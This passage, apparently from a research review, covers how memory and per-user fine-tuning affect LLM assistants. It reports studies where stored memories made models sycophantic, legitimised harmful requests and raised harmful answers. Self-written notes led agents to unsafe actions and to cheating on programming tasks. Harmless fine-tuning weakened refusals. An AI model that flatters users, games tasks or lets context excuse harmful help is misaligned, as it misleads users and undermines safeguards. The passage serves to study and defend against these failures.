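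These rates are still very high, though the search for samples that cause failures inflated them. Failures fell substantially when the researchers switched the memories off, so memory made already sycophantic models much more so. Differences between topics are less certain, because the highest failure rate, 98.6% for financial questions, came from only four questions.

### What PRISK's percentages measure

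*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a framework called PRISK. The models answered questions with no personal information, with a profile of ten attributes, with retrieved conversations, and with both. The paper reports average degradation of 45.9% for irrelevant personalisation, 41.7% for preference narrowing and 61.7% for sycophantic bias.

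These figures are drops in points on three scales from 0 to 100, comparing answers with no personal information to answers with both kinds. They are not the share of answers that went wrong.

| Effect | What a high score means | No personal information | Profile and conversations | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personalisation | The answer avoids needless personal references | 100 | 54 | 45.9 |
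| Preference narrowing | The answer includes most of the options useful to this user | 81 | 40 | 41.7 |
| Sycophantic bias | The answer doesn't drift towards the user's preferences | 87 | 25 | 61.7 |

The scores for irrelevant personalisation and sycophancy come from a language model's ratings on a five-point scale, on which the drops amount to about 1.8 and 2.5 points. Preference narrowing is a proportion:

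useful options the answer includes / all options useful to this user

If ten ways of finding work would suit the user in the running example, the assistant would mention about eight without the personal information and four with it.

The drop in the first row is a poor measure of harm, because an assistant with no personal information has none to mention and its starting score is bound to be close to 100. When Wang and colleagues added profiles to ordinary maths and knowledge questions, accuracy fell by no more than 4.3%. Many of the needless references were evidently irritating but didn't make the answer wrong.

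The sycophancy result is more worrying. When the researchers reversed a preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side, so the models were basing their conclusions on the preference. The profile lowered the five-point rating by 2.08, compared with 0.56 for retrieved conversations. Models can be very sycophantic without either. With no profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided 67.5% of the time with people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong.

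PRISK probably overstates how often this happens in everyday use, because the researchers wrote conversations close to the subject of each question to make the models more likely to personalise. Some of the changes may also be welcome. A person who is upset may want an answer that takes their feelings into account, even if a judge marks the reference to them as unnecessary.

### When a harmless memory excuses a harmful request

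Guo and colleagues built PS-Bench to measure intent legitimation. They had five memory systems store and retrieve notes from the everyday conversation histories of ten invented people. They then sent five models harmful requests from existing safety tests, in eight categories such as abuse, self-harm and financial crime. Each model answered both with three retrieved memories and with none, and an automatic judge counted the answers that gave harmful help.

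| Model | Harmful answers without memory | Harmful answers with memory, across the five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The paper reports these changes as increases of 15.8% to 243.7%, relative to each model's starting rate. The largest is DeepSeek's rise from 9.0% to 30.9%. In absolute terms, memory added about 4 to 22 harmful answers per hundred requests.

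To test whether any extra text weakens a model's refusals, Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness, to some of the histories. Harmful answers from GPT-4o increased mainly in the categories related to the theme and stayed level or fell in the others. The content of the memories therefore matters, probably because a related memory provides an innocent reason for the request.

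The researchers also reworded requests to suit each character's life. Without memory, the reworded requests succeeded about as often as the originals, but with memory they succeeded much more often. The increase was largest for a character who had lost family and close friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and small for one whose conversations were mostly about daily routine. If real users show the same pattern, memory weakens safeguards most for the users in greatest need of protection.

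Measurements inside Qwen3-8B fit this explanation. Without memory, the model's internal representations of harmful requests resembled those of other harmful requests. Adding memories moved them towards those of harmless requests. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the shift caused the answers.

The proposed remedy leaves the memories in place. Before answering, the system looks for any that might make the request seem justified and adds a reminder not to use personal information as an excuse. On GPT-4o-mini, this cut harmful answers by an average of 27.4% across three memory systems. With two of them, MemOS and MemU, the rate fell to about 19.5%, below the 23.1% for the model without memory. The remedy hardly changed a score for answering questions about the user's past with MemOS or MemU, but lowered it from 30.0 to 24.4 with A-Mem.

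PS-Bench used older models, sent each harmful request on its own and gave the agents no tools. Its medical and financial categories also include advice, where a person's situation can justify a different answer, so a few of the extra answers may have been defensible.

### Notes that apply too widely

PersistBench and PRISK supplied ready-made memories. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues let models write their own notes after harmless conversations, then tested them on new tasks. An error can enter when the model writes the note or when it uses it. If sc(H) is the set of situations in which the lesson of a conversation H applies, and sc(m) is the set that the note m covers, the note is too broad when

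sc(m) ⊄ sc(H)

If a user tells an agent during a routine file clean-up that it need not keep asking for confirmation, the agent may record that this user never wants to confirm anything. A language model judged 93% of 599 such notes to be broader than the original instruction. In simulated high-stakes tasks, these notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from under 1% to 66–81% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% on Claude Opus 4.7.

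More careful notes would solve only part of the problem. When the agents had the full transcript instead of a note, they still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases.

Requests about feedback had the same effect. In some conversations, users described a painful event and asked for kindness. With notes from these conversations, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3% of the errors in users' maths, up from 22.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the user's poem to a better one 84% of the time, up from 52.5%. The effect was much larger for poems, perhaps because a model can check a calculation but can only judge a poem by taste.

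Other users complained that earlier feedback had been too soft. With notes from those conversations, Opus 4.7 found faults in about 60% of sound arguments, and Claude Fable 5 in 53.9%. Without notes, Opus 4.7 did so in about 1%. A remembered preference can therefore make an assistant too harsh as well as too agreeable, and training a model only to disagree more often wouldn't fix both errors.

Stronger models aren't reliably safer. Liang and colleagues had agents repair outdated software tests, then gave them programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Notes from the honest repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

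### Why safe advice depends on who is asking

Ignoring personal details would prevent these errors, but it would also make some advice more dangerous. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 14,000 scenarios in seven areas, including health, money and relationships. Adding the user's background raised the average safety score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5, which is the 43.2% rise that Luo and colleagues cite.

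That score combines sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well the answer fits the user. A model can hardly fit its answer to someone it knows nothing about, so part of the increase comes from how the score is defined. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) has a similar limitation. Background information improved the results of all eight image-reading models in the study on every measure, but the gains were largest for personal fit and for reasoning that connected the user's situation to the danger.

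In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected advice on health and money from three leading models, then had another model rate the safety of the same answers with and without information about the user. The average rating was about 5 out of 7 without that information, but only 3 when the rating model was told that the user was highly vulnerable. Adding up to five personal details to the question didn't close the gap, even when professionals chose the most relevant ones. The researchers didn't check the ratings against those of human experts, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction was the same for all three models.

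A model may not use a person's profile well even when it has one. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.2% on user-specific safety and GPT-4o scored 20.5%, although both had the user's profile. Wu and colleagues suggest asking for missing details. Their system chose which details to request and raised safety scores by 31.6% with an average of 2.7 questions.

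### When the same detail helps and when it harms

A personal detail should change an answer if it changes the facts the answer depends on. The health condition in the running example matters when the user asks about doses. If the user asks whether a treatment works in general, the condition may affect which points to explain, but it can't change the trial results. In *MemAdapter* (2026), Ning, Meng and colleagues describe a user who is a cardiologist. The user's profession justifies using technical language, but not favouring the user's preferred treatment when the patient's test results support another.

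An assistant usually can't verify what a user has told it. Whether it can rely on an unverified detail depends on whether the detail calls for more caution or less. Let q be the probability that the detail is true, h the harm from giving a dangerous answer to the wrong person, and c the cost of withholding a useful answer. The assistant should become more cautious if

q > c / (c + h)

and less cautious only if

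q > h / (c + h)

If failing to give a needed warning, or giving dangerous information to the wrong person, does 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary warning or refusal, the model should warn when the risk is more than 1% likely to be real and release the information only when the user is more than 99% likely to be entitled to it. An unverified note about an illness is therefore enough reason to warn about a dose, but one saying that the user is a doctor isn't enough to release dangerous information. People who want such information also have a reason to lie about themselves.

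Even a verified detail may not be enough to judge a request. The hiker in PS-Bench really did go hiking, but that doesn't show what they would do with the instructions.

*PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a guardrail that builds a profile from past chats and uses it to set safety rules for each user. By the reasoning above, such a system would be safest if unverified details could only tighten the rules. But a mistaken note about depression could then lead the assistant to withhold ordinary information for months, and c grows with every refusal.

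### How fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals

Per-user fine-tuning can affect a model's judgement without storing any readable memory. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model answer harmful requests that it had previously refused. A likely reason is that this training rewards the model only for reproducing the user's data. If the data contains many helpful replies and no refusals, the training does nothing to preserve the model's tendency to refuse, and changes to the weights can accidentally weaken that tendency.

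Later results are mixed. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes through the data, then decreased. By the end, a one-billion-parameter Llama model was less safe on average, two eight-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. But when 5% of the training examples were harmful, attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time.

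Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals but doesn't always, so a provider has to test each combination of model and data. That is harder when every user has a separate set of weights. These experiments also used small models and standard datasets, and one person's messages could have a different effect. A provider should also test how the model handles private information, because this got worse after training on emotional conversations.

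Providers can mix examples of safe behaviour into the user's data, but *DataRx* (2026) found that randomly chosen examples gave very inconsistent results. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) proposes keeping safety and personal weights separate. During training, a temporary add-on makes the model answer harmful requests, so training pushes the user's own weights less in that direction. The provider then replaces it with an add-on that strengthens refusals. The same two add-ons can serve every user, which keeps the provider's costs low. *RefusalGuard* (2026) instead restricts how training can change the model's internal representations, and kept successful attacks close to zero even after training on harmful examples.

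### Reducing the influence of memories

The simplest remedy for sycophancy caused by stored memories is to show the model fewer of them. In PersistBench, a strict filter that kept only memories very similar to the question cut the sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%. But it also raised the rate of failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%, so there was little benefit left in storing them. Using a language model to choose the memories hardly reduced sycophancy, probably because a user's opinion about a subject looks relevant to a question about that subject.

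Asking the model to consider whether it needs the personal information works well against needless references to it. In PRISK, this instruction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding such references from 15.6 to 91.0. It helped less with the other problems. GPT-5.4-mini's score for avoiding sycophancy rose from 20.3 to 48.0, far below the 99.5 it achieved without personal information, and its share of useful options rose only from 39.1% to 45.4%.

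MemAdapter starts from the finding that accurate and relevant memories can still mislead a model. When Ning and colleagues added such memories, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 77.3%. Every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The percentages would fit a test of as few as 75 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The method keeps the memory fixed and considers hypothetical tasks where it might come up, to work out where its influence would be appropriate, rather than comparing answers with and without the memory. For the cardiologist, it might allow the user's profession to affect the wording but not the choice of treatment. It then applies these limits to the actual request and checks that each part of the answer rests on suitable evidence.

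In tests of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with five memory systems, MemAdapter reduced the sycophancy failure rate on PersistBench from 76.5–82% to 51–58.5%. The model failed to use helpful memories less often with two of the systems and more often with the other three, where the worst increase was from 3% to 9%. This is a much better trade-off than strict filtering, but the model still failed on more than half of the sycophancy samples.

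The loss of personalisation was clearer with a stronger model. On MemSyco-Bench, MemAdapter improved GPT-5.6 Sol's overall accuracy with all five memory systems, but with three of them it reduced accuracy on tasks that called for personalised answers by 4 to 9 points. MemAdapter also makes several calls to the model for each answer. When Ning and colleagues used three calls for ordinary reflection instead, they got roughly three-quarters of the improvement in the two memory systems they describe in most detail. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the model more chances to reconsider, which a provider could do without MemAdapter.
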